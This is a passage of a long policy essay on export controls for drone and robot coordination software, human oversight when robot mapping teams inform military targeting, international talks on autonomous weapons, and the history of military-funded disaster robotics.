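Supporters of wider controls can point to the gaps. American rules may restrict software that coordinates drones but not similar software for ground robots, even though China's army has invited bids for robot dogs that scout together. The August 2026 rule relies heavily on flight time, which has little to do with how well a team searches. Ten drones that each fly for 25 minutes can map a building faster than one that flies for three hours.

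Parts of the US government already treat coordination as a military feature. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission tentatively decided to ban imports of some foreign "military-grade" drones, including those with swarming or infrared technology. It warned that swarms "can overwhelm defenses" and provide persistent surveillance (ChinaTechNews.com, *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones*, 2026). Supporters of such restrictions might ask why the software for a team of walking robots is so easy to export if swarms are dangerous enough to keep out of the country.

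Much of the technology is already public, from frontier exploration to the Zhejiang group's code for its forest drones. A new export-control entry for coordination software would miss all of this unless governments also restricted publication, which would hurt every laboratory that builds on shared code. The entry could still slow down buyers who want a tested product with support, especially militias without programmers.

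The Commerce Department made a similar argument about hardware. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), the bureau concluded that many of the old thresholds no longer made meaningful national security distinctions because commercial drones were widely available. It also worried that licence requirements were driving foreign partners to other suppliers. These are sound reasons to ease controls on drones that anyone can buy elsewhere, but they are weaker for coordination software that few companies sell.

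China, the largest source of those other suppliers, has been adding export controls. *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US* (Zhang, 2026) reports that from 5 August 2026 China began case-by-case reviews of exports to the United States of listed drones, key components and related technology. Broader rules took effect on 18 November and require licences for drones, critical components, software and technology above certain technical thresholds, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026). Rescue services that buy Chinese drones to avoid US export paperwork may therefore have to wait for a licence from China.

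Critics of wider controls can also point to delays for rescuers. FIU tells its researchers that a routine deemed export licence can take up to 60 days and that the review for an overseas shipment can take up to 18 months. That guidance predates the 2026 rules, and many drones no longer need a licence. For those that do, even 60 days is too long after an earthquake, when rescuers have to find trapped people within days.

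American fire brigades face a related problem with imports. Since September 2026, drones with built-in thermal imagers, which can find lost people at night, have carried a 100% tariff, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). The tariff is at most 15% on qualifying products from the EU, Japan and some other partners, and at most 10% on British ones. To get these lower rates, importers have to certify that substantially all the critical components and technology come from those places or the United States. A brigade that pays the full rate on a $10,000 drone owes another $10,000 in tariffs.

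A narrow exemption might satisfy both sides better than widening or loosening the list. In 2025, the Department of State added large uncrewed underwater vehicles to the Munitions List but exempted some of their civil uses. Operators can temporarily take vehicles of up to 8,000 pounds abroad without a licence for purposes such as scientific research, as long as no foreign person gains ownership or control. A similar exemption for drones would let an American team take coordinating drones to an earthquake abroad and bring them home afterwards. It would not help the Chilean service in the example, which wants its own drones.

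The State Department considered this safe enough because the vehicles are highly suitable for civilian work and some American companies use them to provide a service rather than selling them. Rescue teams also provide a service, but it is harder to keep track of a drone in a disaster zone than on a research ship. Someone could get a listed flight controller from a lost drone, so the exemption might require teams to encrypt the controller's software and report losses.

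### What the licensing figures can settle

Governments publish very little that would show whether the controls burden rescuers or stop armies. For the interim rule of January 2026, the Commerce Department estimated that exporters would submit 30 fewer licence applications a year. The Federal Register notice puts the time to fill in each one at 29.4 minutes, so the saving comes to less than 15 hours a year for the whole country:

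30 × 29.4 minutes = 882 minutes ≈ 14.7 hours

This low estimate leaves out the time companies spend working out which entry applies, the wait for an answer and the sales that nobody attempts. It also predates the much larger changes in August. The rule drew only 13 public comments, which is too few to show how the rules affect rescue services in general. The comments were broadly supportive, according to DLA Piper (2026).

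In its 2025 rule, the State Department wrote that it had no useful estimates of how often exporters would apply to export the items it was adding, or to which countries. It argued that quantitative analysis would not be useful because the value of a control depends on what an item can do. That reasoning may be fair for a new fighter aircraft, but it is less convincing for the swarming entry, because the same function serves both rescue teams and armies. A regulator should also want to know how many rescue projects the control delays.

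A high approval rate would not show that the licensing system is lenient either, because the system may have deterred most people from applying. Suppose 100 foreign rescue groups want coordinating drones from the United States. Eighty give up when they hear about the licence, and 19 of the other 20 get one. The government could truthfully report an approval rate of 95%, although 81 groups went without.

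The benefits are just as hard to measure, because the licensing office rarely learns whether a refused buyer found an equivalent elsewhere. Prosecutions reveal some evasion, but a rise in cases could mean more smuggling or better investigation.

The two departments could collect better evidence without changing any controls. They could record whether each application involves a rescue service, how long the decision takes and whether the applicant withdraws. They could also ask universities which projects had dropped a foreign student, a sponsor or a shipment because of the rules. To estimate the military benefit, they could follow up a sample of refusals to see whether the buyer found a substitute and how many months that took. Some of the answers would have to stay secret, but the departments could publish the totals.

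## Human oversight when a robot team's map is used for targeting

Governments use export licences to control who may buy a team of exploring robots, but once an army has one, the safety of the people on its map depends on how carefully soldiers check the robots' reports before acting on them. Governments often respond to worries about military robots by promising that a person will decide whether to attack. They can easily keep that promise with a mapping team, because the robots carry no weapons and somebody else has to fire. It is much harder to make sure that this person has the time and information to notice a mistake.

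### From a map to an attack

"Kill chain" is a military term for the sequence from finding something to attacking it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional one in six stages: collecting sensor data, surveillance, identification, selecting a target, the strike and an assessment afterwards. In the story, software scans satellite images of a town for changes and flags twelve sites in a month. The army lists all twelve as potential targets, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go.

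A robot team could carry out the early stages of such a chain. A drone maps a house, and its detection software finds a person in the back room. The supervisor judges the person to be a fighter and puts a marker on the common operating picture. An officer several kilometres away sees the marker and orders an attack. The officer may never see the drone's photograph, and the supervisor may not have known that the marker would lead to an attack.

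An error at any of these steps can direct the attack at the wrong people. A small error in the map's orientation, for example, can put a distant marker on the house next door. Suppose that the marker is in the right house 95% of the time, that the detection is a real person 90% of the time, that the identification is right 90% of the time, and that the person is still there 80% of the time when the attack comes. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps went right, then

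P(the attack hits the intended fighter's position) = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.62

An officer who sees "90%" beside the symbol might take it for the reliability of the whole report, although it describes only the identification.

Navigation errors can kill even when the software recognises its target correctly. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) cites a New York Times report on a Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. The drones were beyond their operators' control and had been trained to aim at fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. Unlike these drones, a mapping team is not a weapon, but a wrong position on its map could also lead a human gunner to kill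 civilians.

People make such mistakes without robots too. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recalls a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he wants people to keep the decision to kill.

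His experience is also a warning about shared maps, because several reports can agree and still be wrong. If a map merges three sightings into one marker, an officer can't tell whether three observers saw something independently or two of them repeated the first one's report. Software could keep the sightings separate, but the screen would be more cluttered.

### Where the rules on autonomous weapons begin

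States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The US Department of Defense defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and identify candidates and point them out to the operator.

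The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are, and systems that are not weapon systems. The same exploration software can therefore fall inside or outside it:

| Arrangement | Status under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| Robots map a building so that engineers can repair it | Not covered |
| Robots put detections on a shared map, and a separate unit may attack | Probably not covered |
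| A weapon system includes the robots, which point out targets for an operator to choose | Covered as a semi-autonomous weapon |
| A weapon system picks targets from the detections and attacks them without further intervention | Covered as an autonomous weapon |

The boundary between the second and third rows is uncertain. The directive uses the definition of a weapon system in the defence department's dictionary, which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that a missile unit's scouting robots belong to its weapon system if the unit has no other way to find targets. The argument is much weaker if the robots only add markers to a map that many units use, even though one of those markers may determine who is killed.

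In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, propose that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include any software that commands munitions and can select and engage targets without an operator. That would not cover a mapping team whose findings go to a person. But they also write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which describes a mapping team well.

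Their main example, Ukraine's battlefield management system Delta, shows why the boundary is hard to draw, because no single added function obviously turned it from a map into part of a weapon. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to help soldiers in Donbas see what was in front of them. Developers added functions as the war required, including analyzing live video and telling friend from foe. Delta now combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors with reports that civilians send through chatbots.

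A rule that applies from the point where software marks a person or an object as a possible target would be more workable than one covering everything that can lead to a kill. The second rule would be too broad because it would include weather forecasts and road maps. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing categories, which people routinely confuse. Clearer categories would help officials decide about armed systems but would have little effect on unarmed scouts unless the exclusion also changed.

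### What the law requires before an attack

The laws of war apply whether or not a robot counts as a weapon. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States is not one of them, but it accepts that armies must distinguish civilians from fighters and take feasible precautions.

Distinction means that an army may attack only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must assume that they are. A detection labelled "person with rifle" does not by itself remove that doubt.

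Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be military. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances. If an officer has ten minutes and a spare drone, a second look at a doorway is feasible. It may not be if the unit is under fire, and the officer may then have to decide from the existing map.

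These duties fall on the people who attack, wherever their information came from. To meet them, an officer needs to know how old a sighting is, how accurate its position is, and whether a person or only a program identified the target. The treaty does not require a map to include any of this. An officer can therefore act in good faith on a marker that omits the most important doubt about a target, and it may be hard to establish afterwards who should have known about it.

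Article 36 of the same treaty applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A robot team that only maps is not a weapon, but lawyers disagree about whether it can be a means or method of warfare. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, argues in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* that states should review software that shapes decisions to attack, even if it does not fire a weapon.

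Armies can reply that they have always used binoculars, radios and maps without asking lawyers to approve each one, and that Article 57 already applies to every attack. This argument is convincing for a robot that only measures walls, but less convincing for software that labels people, because the software's errors depend on choices made long before the attack. A reviewer with test data could discover that the software mistakes shovels for rifles at dusk, which an officer in the field can't do.

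A review might still change little. States carry out their own reviews and do not have to publish them, and a robot mapping team has so many lawful uses that a reviewer would almost never reject it outright. A review would be most useful if it set conditions, such as a rule that nobody may attack based on a night-time detection unless someone has confirmed it in another way. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the US military buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but does not require them for unarmed platforms.

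### How many robots one person can supervise

Roboticists have a simple formula for how many robots one person can run, a number that Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two American computer scientists, called fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works usefully without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the person then spends on it:

number of robots ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

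If each robot can work alone for 4 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one supervisor can handle 240 ÷ 30 + 1 = 9 robots. While one robot works alone, the supervisor attends to the other eight and returns to it just as it needs help.

Better autonomy lengthens the neglect time, so one person can send more robots out. But more robots also produce more detections. Suppose that ten robots explore entirely by themselves, that each sends one detection every five minutes, and that each detection takes 30 seconds to review:

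10 × 30 seconds = 300 seconds = 5 minutes

Reviewing now takes all of the supervisor's time, leaving none to look at the merged map, help a stuck robot or talk to a commander.

Even this assumes that detections arrive at perfectly regular intervals. If they arrive at random, some have to wait while the supervisor deals with others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay before a review starts:

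average wait = share of time busy × review time ÷ (2 × (1 − share of time busy))

| Robots | Share of the supervisor's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 9 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Detections often come in bunches, which makes the wait for review longer. In the SubT final, one CERBERUS robot sent a burst of 30 false alarms, which would have taken 15 minutes to review at 30 seconds each.

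Experiments have found a similar limit. In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues had volunteers search a simulated disaster site for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots. In the full version of the task, the volunteers set the robots' routes and steered their cameras. They did best with eight robots. As robots were added, the volunteers' workload rose and each robot contributed less. The researchers concluded that one person can directly control at most 8 to 12 robots.

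Today's robots choose their own routes, so a supervisor could probably manage more of them than those volunteers did. But according to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. Armies have a strong reason to reduce that number, and software that finds targets is one way to do it.

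A supervisor who falls behind can always spend less time on each detection. At 15 seconds each, the ten robots' detections would take only half of the supervisor's time, but this would solve the unit's problem only if the supervisor didn't miss anything important by reviewing detections faster. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported in September that critics at a hearing in Washington had raised this concern about AI in general.

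### Whether people correct the software

Oversight also depends on people being willing to overrule a machine. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants played drone operators who saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of the images as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer.

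The robot's advice was random, but participants changed their answers in most cases when it contradicted them, and about two thirds of the time in the online experiment. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers about 50%. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims beforehand and urged them to take the task seriously.

This is good evidence that people who are unsure will defer to a machine that sounds confident, even when deciding whether to kill. It is weaker evidence about trained soldiers, who can look at an image for longer and may know how often their software fails. The experiment also used images that were deliberately hard to remember, and deferring to advice is reasonable if you have forgotten what you saw and believe the adviser is competent.

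How much this matters can be worked out for the earlier example of software that tries to pick out 2 fighters among 48 civilians. Suppose that a reviewer who judges independently rejects 80% of the flagged civilians and, by mistake, 10% of the flagged fighters. Now suppose that the reviewer gives way to the software in two thirds of those disagreements:

| | Fighters still flagged | Civilians still flagged | Share who are fighters |
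|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1.80 | 4.80 | 27% |
| Independent review | 1.62 | 0.96 | 63% |
| Review that mostly defers | 1.74 | 3.52 | 33% |

In both reviewed cases, a government could truthfully report that a person approved every target. But even the independent reviewer leaves an average of almost one civilian on the list, so an army that took approval as proof that every target was legitimate would still attack civilians.

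Training may help supervisors, but a little of it could make them rely too much on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A one-hour introduction might leave an army's supervisors knowing just enough to be in the group most likely to over-rely on AI.

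### American policy in 2026

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before soldiers use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some defensive systems that destroy objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

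If an operator has to approve each engagement, as in the Fort Knox trial, a weapon system can therefore legally count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review. The directive requires understandable displays and realistic testing for semi-autonomous weapons. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of robots per operator, so a system can stay in this category even if approvals are rushed.

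In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but in early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can control, meaning that they can monitor the results and take corrective action. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system that soldiers depend on, or prevent its use. This requirement matters more to companies that make rescue robots, because a supplier to the US military might have to give up controls such as geofencing and withholding updates, which Righetti and Boulanin suggested as ways to limit misuse. The buyer would then be responsible for almost all oversight.

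Some members of Congress worry about what a quick revision could remove. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just added a requirement for human judgment to its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft repeats the directive's phrase and adds that people must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) credit that provision to Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

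A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite by itself. But "appropriate" would be as vague in a law as it is now, and a court or an inspector would have trouble concluding that 15 seconds per detection was inappropriate.

The department also has few people to do the checking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Of 64 planned efforts, 29 were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because officials were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

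Plans to use more robots have firmer deadlines. The department wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027 and intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). These deadlines don't mean the command will be careless. Its work could include testing and training from the start, but someone would have to create posts and set dates for those too.

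### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, but the CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without starting them. States agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A group of government experts will write the text in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

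Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed going straight to treaty negotiations. They and their supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets, and they think time is short. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

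The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It had also said in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. ABC News reports that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons, and under the consensus rule either country alone could have blocked a treaty mandate.

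Russia is right that the duties of distinction and precaution apply to an attack with an autonomous weapon. But a general duty to do everything feasible is hard to enforce when nobody has to keep a record of what was done. More specific rules could fix that, which is a good argument for the seven states' position. Voluntary norms could contain the same details and might be ready sooner, but they would lack inspections and penalties, as the robot makers' pledge against arming robots does.

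Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a mandate to write a text, but the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can still refuse to make it binding in 2028.

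Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would avoid the CCW's consensus rule, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia joined neither of the earlier treaties.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover mapping teams, because UN guidance describes these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The experts could include requirements for the information people rely on when they approve an attack, but states that can't agree on rules for the weapons may be reluctant to add rules for mapping robots.

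### Measures that would reach mapping teams

Armies could adopt several measures, starting with logs, without waiting for a treaty or settling what counts as a weapon. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires the technology and data sources of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be auditable, and the department's ethical principles for AI call for auditable methods and data in its AI generally. A useful log for a robot mapping team would keep the original image, the estimated position, the software version, who confirmed or changed each marker, and how long they looked at it.

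The CERBERUS team's experience in SubT supports this measure, because the team examined its own run and found what had caused the burst of false alarms. Logs would also show when reviews were rushed. For example, 240 approvals in an hour leave an average of 15 seconds for each. But logs help mostly after the fact, and only if somebody reads them. An enemy might also capture a robot and read its log, so an army would need to encrypt the logs.

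Showing operators how confident the system is in its map could help them before an attack. Experimental support comes from an aviation study, McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with software that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the software was overall, while the other half saw its current confidence as it changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

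A robot supervisor might benefit in the same way, but may never learn who was in the doorway, whereas pilots soon feel whether their response has worked. The confidence figure also has to be accurate. If the software shows 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time on a new kind of street, the figure will mislead people more than a plain symbol would. Engineers can test this by comparing the stated figures with the results on scenes that are new to the software.

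Limits on sharing would control who receives each part of the map. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* advises aid organisations to use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one for which they collected it. Following that principle, a rescue team could share the locations of open routes and gas leaks widely, but send people's positions only to medics and delete them after the rescue. TAK already lets users choose who receives a marker. Nobody seems to have tested how well such limits hold in an emergency. They could hinder a second rescue team that needs the positions the first one withheld, and they can't stop anyone from copying a screen.

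The last measure is separate approval for a change of use. Directive 3000.09 already requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. An army could apply the same idea to unarmed robots, so that a commander with permission to use them for finding casualties would need another approval before their detections could go to a unit that attacks. The reviewers would ask for tests on scenes with civilians and limit how long a sighting may stay on the map and how many robots each person may supervise.

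CSIS comes closest to proposing this when it asks for the directive to cover software as well as munitions, though its main aim is to help the United States lead in autonomous warfare. No published trial shows that such approvals prevent mistaken attacks. The argument for them is that much changes between the two uses, especially the harm a false alarm can do. An army could learn more by giving experienced officers the same recorded detections, some of them wrong, with and without these measures, and counting how many mistaken attacks they would have ordered.

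## What military ties do for and to disaster response

The first known use of robots to search for disaster victims was at the World Trade Center in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Military money and contacts helped get them there. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) gives the fullest account of the search. Robin Murphy, a computer scientist, led one of the four robot teams on the site and has since spent much of her career on rescue robots.

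### The World Trade Center

Most of the robots came from DARPA's Tactical Mobile Robots programme or its contractors. The programme developed machines that one or two people could carry on their backs, for hostage rescue and military search and rescue. John Blitch, an army officer, had managed it until a few months before the attacks. He had helped respond to the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, then written a master's thesis on rescue robots, co-advised by Murphy. By September 2001 he was running the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), which coordinated the teams in New York.

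Blitch's contacts saved time. Platt writes in *THE USE OF ROBOTS AS A SEARCH TOOL* that New York's emergency management office asked for CRASAR directly, and that Blitch already had an understanding with a senior officer that he would come if needed. The first operators arrived within six hours of the attacks and had robots in the rubble shortly after midnight.

Rescuers wanted the robots because they could go deeper than other tools. A camera on a pole reached about 2 metres into the pile, while the robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres. Many of the gaps were less than a metre wide and still hot from the fires below. Over the first ten days, rescuers called the robots out eight times but used them on only four of those shifts, inspecting eight gaps. The robots found several sets of human remains and no survivors. Their operators missed some remains that the robots' cameras had passed.

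The lack of survivors is weak evidence against the robots, because human search teams often went a whole 12-hour shift without being allowed onto the pile. The search is stronger evidence that autonomous navigation was not ready for the rubble, since operators steered every robot by remote control and none of the navigation software from rescue contests or related DARPA programmes could run on a machine tough enough to work there.

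The rescuers preferred two robot models that Inuktun built for inspecting pipes and air ducts. They were the size of a shoebox, weighed 4.5 kilograms and trailed a cable for power and data. One of the two went on seven of the eight call-outs. The rescue teams used the Solem, a larger bomb disposal robot, only once, when they had 20 minutes before the cranes restarted and needed something faster. They turned down the PackBot, a product of the DARPA programme, because it was obviously still a prototype.

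Murphy repeated in Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025) that the robots the military had developed to enter buildings and look for enemy fighters were too big, and that only shoebox-sized ones were used in the pile. Her earlier article records that the Solem was used once, but the point holds. DARPA therefore contributed mostly people, organisation and money in New York. The machine that suited rescuers best came from civilian industry, but without DARPA's help the pipe robots might have stayed in their warehouses.

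### Later disasters

By 2016, responders had used robots in 49 more disasters in 17 countries, according to CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*. They used ground robots in 24 of these, and most were models that had been in New York. Inuktun's robots went into mines and collapsed buildings, and PackBots searched the cathedral in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. This is good evidence that the military programme had a lasting benefit, although the count doesn't measure how many lives the robots saved.

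After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, PackBots and Talons, another American model with a military background, went into areas where radiation made it dangerous to send people. PackBots first entered the reactor buildings in April, about five weeks after the accident. Quince, a rescue robot developed by civilian universities in Japan, joined them in June. The military models were ready sooner, which supports the case for joint development, but civilian researchers were also able to build a robot for the job.

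The accident in turn influenced military research. *Eight Teams Earn DARPA Funds for 2014 Robotics Finals* (Pellerin, 2013) traces the DARPA Robotics Challenge to the agency's scientists watching events at Fukushima. According to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), 23 teams competed in the final for $3.5 million in prizes, and a South Korean team won. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks on its own power supply, with very poor communications. A defence agency paid for this research on a civilian emergency, but the final came four years after the accident, too late to help the workers at Fukushima.

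In other disasters, military designs would have been no use. When a mine in Crandall Canyon, Utah, collapsed on six miners in 2007, searchers lowered a robot that Inuktun had built for the purpose down a borehole 22 centimetres wide. The Solem, at 37 centimetres wide, would not have fitted. The robot did not find the miners, and three rescue workers also died.

After the February 2023 earthquakes, which killed more than 50,000 people in Türkiye, the country flew military drones over the ruined cities to survey the damage and help direct rescuers. An army with such drones already in the air can get pictures quickly. But CRASAR had pointed out after earlier earthquakes that an overhead view mainly helps with checking roads and judging the extent of damage, while rescuers searching a collapsed building most need to see inside it. Nobody seems to have estimated how many lives the flights saved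 in Türkiye.

### Why so few robots have worked as teams

Robots have rarely worked in disasters as autonomous teams, the way they do in cave exploration contests. In *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, a review written mostly around 2015, Schneider and Wildermuth (2019) knew of no multi-robot system that had worked alongside a real rescue team. The main reason they give is that steering one robot is hard enough, and steering several is probably beyond even the best operators.

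*The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, by Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues, mentions two partial exceptions: robots that together made 3D maps of damaged buildings after Japan's 2011 earthquake, and a team from TRADR, a European research project, that inspected buildings after the 2016 earthquake in central Italy. Both were surveys of damage, where a slow or failed run does much less harm than in a search for survivors.

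Rescuers have not been asking for better autonomy, though it would help with steering. CRASAR found that rescuers preferred remote control for almost every task, because disasters are unpredictable and they want to see what the robot sees and change the plan at once. It also found that two people ran a robot in rubble far better than one. An operator busy with driving could miss a victim. At two people per robot, a team of six robots would need twelve operators, and a rescue service would probably prefer to have those people digging.

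Cost and reliability were obstacles too. Early rescue robots cost between $35,000 and $400,000 and often broke down within 20 hours of use. Prices have fallen since, but Murphy says fire and rescue services are still adopting ground robots at a "glacially slow" pace. A service that buys one may not need it for years, and by then the robot is out of date and nobody knows how to use it.

Rescuers have been quicker to adopt software that analyses drone pictures. Texas A&M (2026) reports that people from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico have trained on CLARKE, a program that grades the damage to each building and colour-codes it on a map. Most exploring robots have not got this far with fire brigades, though training does not show that the agencies use CLARKE in disasters.

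### The Triage Challenge

DARPA's Triage Challenge is the best recent test of whether military funding produces something that rescuers want. It has both military and civilian aims. DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* cites earthquakes and large accidents among the reasons for better triage, or deciding whom to treat first. Scenarios in the 2025 round included a plane crash in daylight and an attack on a convoy at night.

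The results of that round, as published by DARPA, suggest that skill in one setting does not carry over fully to another:

| Team | Funding | Plane crash | Night attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | DARPA | 536 | 192 |
| RoboScout | DARPA | 383 | 247 |
| Coordinated Robotics | Own | 267 | 279 |
| UAS-DTU | Own | 109 | 278 |

DART won overall and scored twice as many points as Coordinated Robotics in the crash scenario, but the two self-funded teams did best in the dark. Luck may explain some of this, since each team had only one score per scenario. The table is still a good reason for a fire brigade to ask how a robot team performed in conditions like the brigade's own, not just where it finished.

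RoboScout won the 2026 final, held at Disaster City, a training site for rescuers in Texas. Jeremy Pamplin, the retired army doctor who manages the programme, explains in Violante's report that triage is hard to improve because nobody can study real disasters like laboratory experiments. Staging disasters with known casualties partly solves that problem, and civilian services could hardly have afforded to do so for three years.

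The scoring is less helpful for judging the benefit to patients. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights for the part in which robots worked with medics:

score = 0.25 × location + 0.25 × first assessment + 0.20 × treatment + 0.15 × evacuation order + 0.15 × first evacuations

A team could score 100 on both of the tasks its machines do, location and first assessment, while its medics score only 40 on the other three. Its total would be 50 + 20 = 70. A team that scores 70 on every task gets the same total, although its medics treated many more of the badly injured in time. The score also does not compare either team with medics working alone, and a rescue service would need that comparison before buying the robots.

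DARPA awarded a 15-point bonus for mostly autonomous operation, regardless of how the casualties fared. The bonus makes sense for a research agency, since one person cannot steer a whole team of robots, but it rewards something rescuers had mostly not asked for. DARPA will have been right to push for autonomy if the robots prove reliable, but otherwise rescuers will have more machines that they did not choose.

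### Second-hand equipment

Schneider and Wildermuth found that most of the professional ground robots in rescue work came from bomb disposal. They tended to be slow tracked vehicles with an arm for handling explosives, and driving one up a flight of stairs took a lot of training. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology that rescuers still usually get their ground robots as donations from the military.

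A donated robot is better than none, and a bomb disposal model is useful in a chemical plant or a damaged reactor. But a service that gets its robots through donations does not have to decide what it needs, set aside money for training or press a manufacturer for a smaller model. Donations may therefore partly explain why commitment to the technology is low. Alternatively, services with little interest in robots may accept donations because they would never buy any, and nobody has compared the two explanations.

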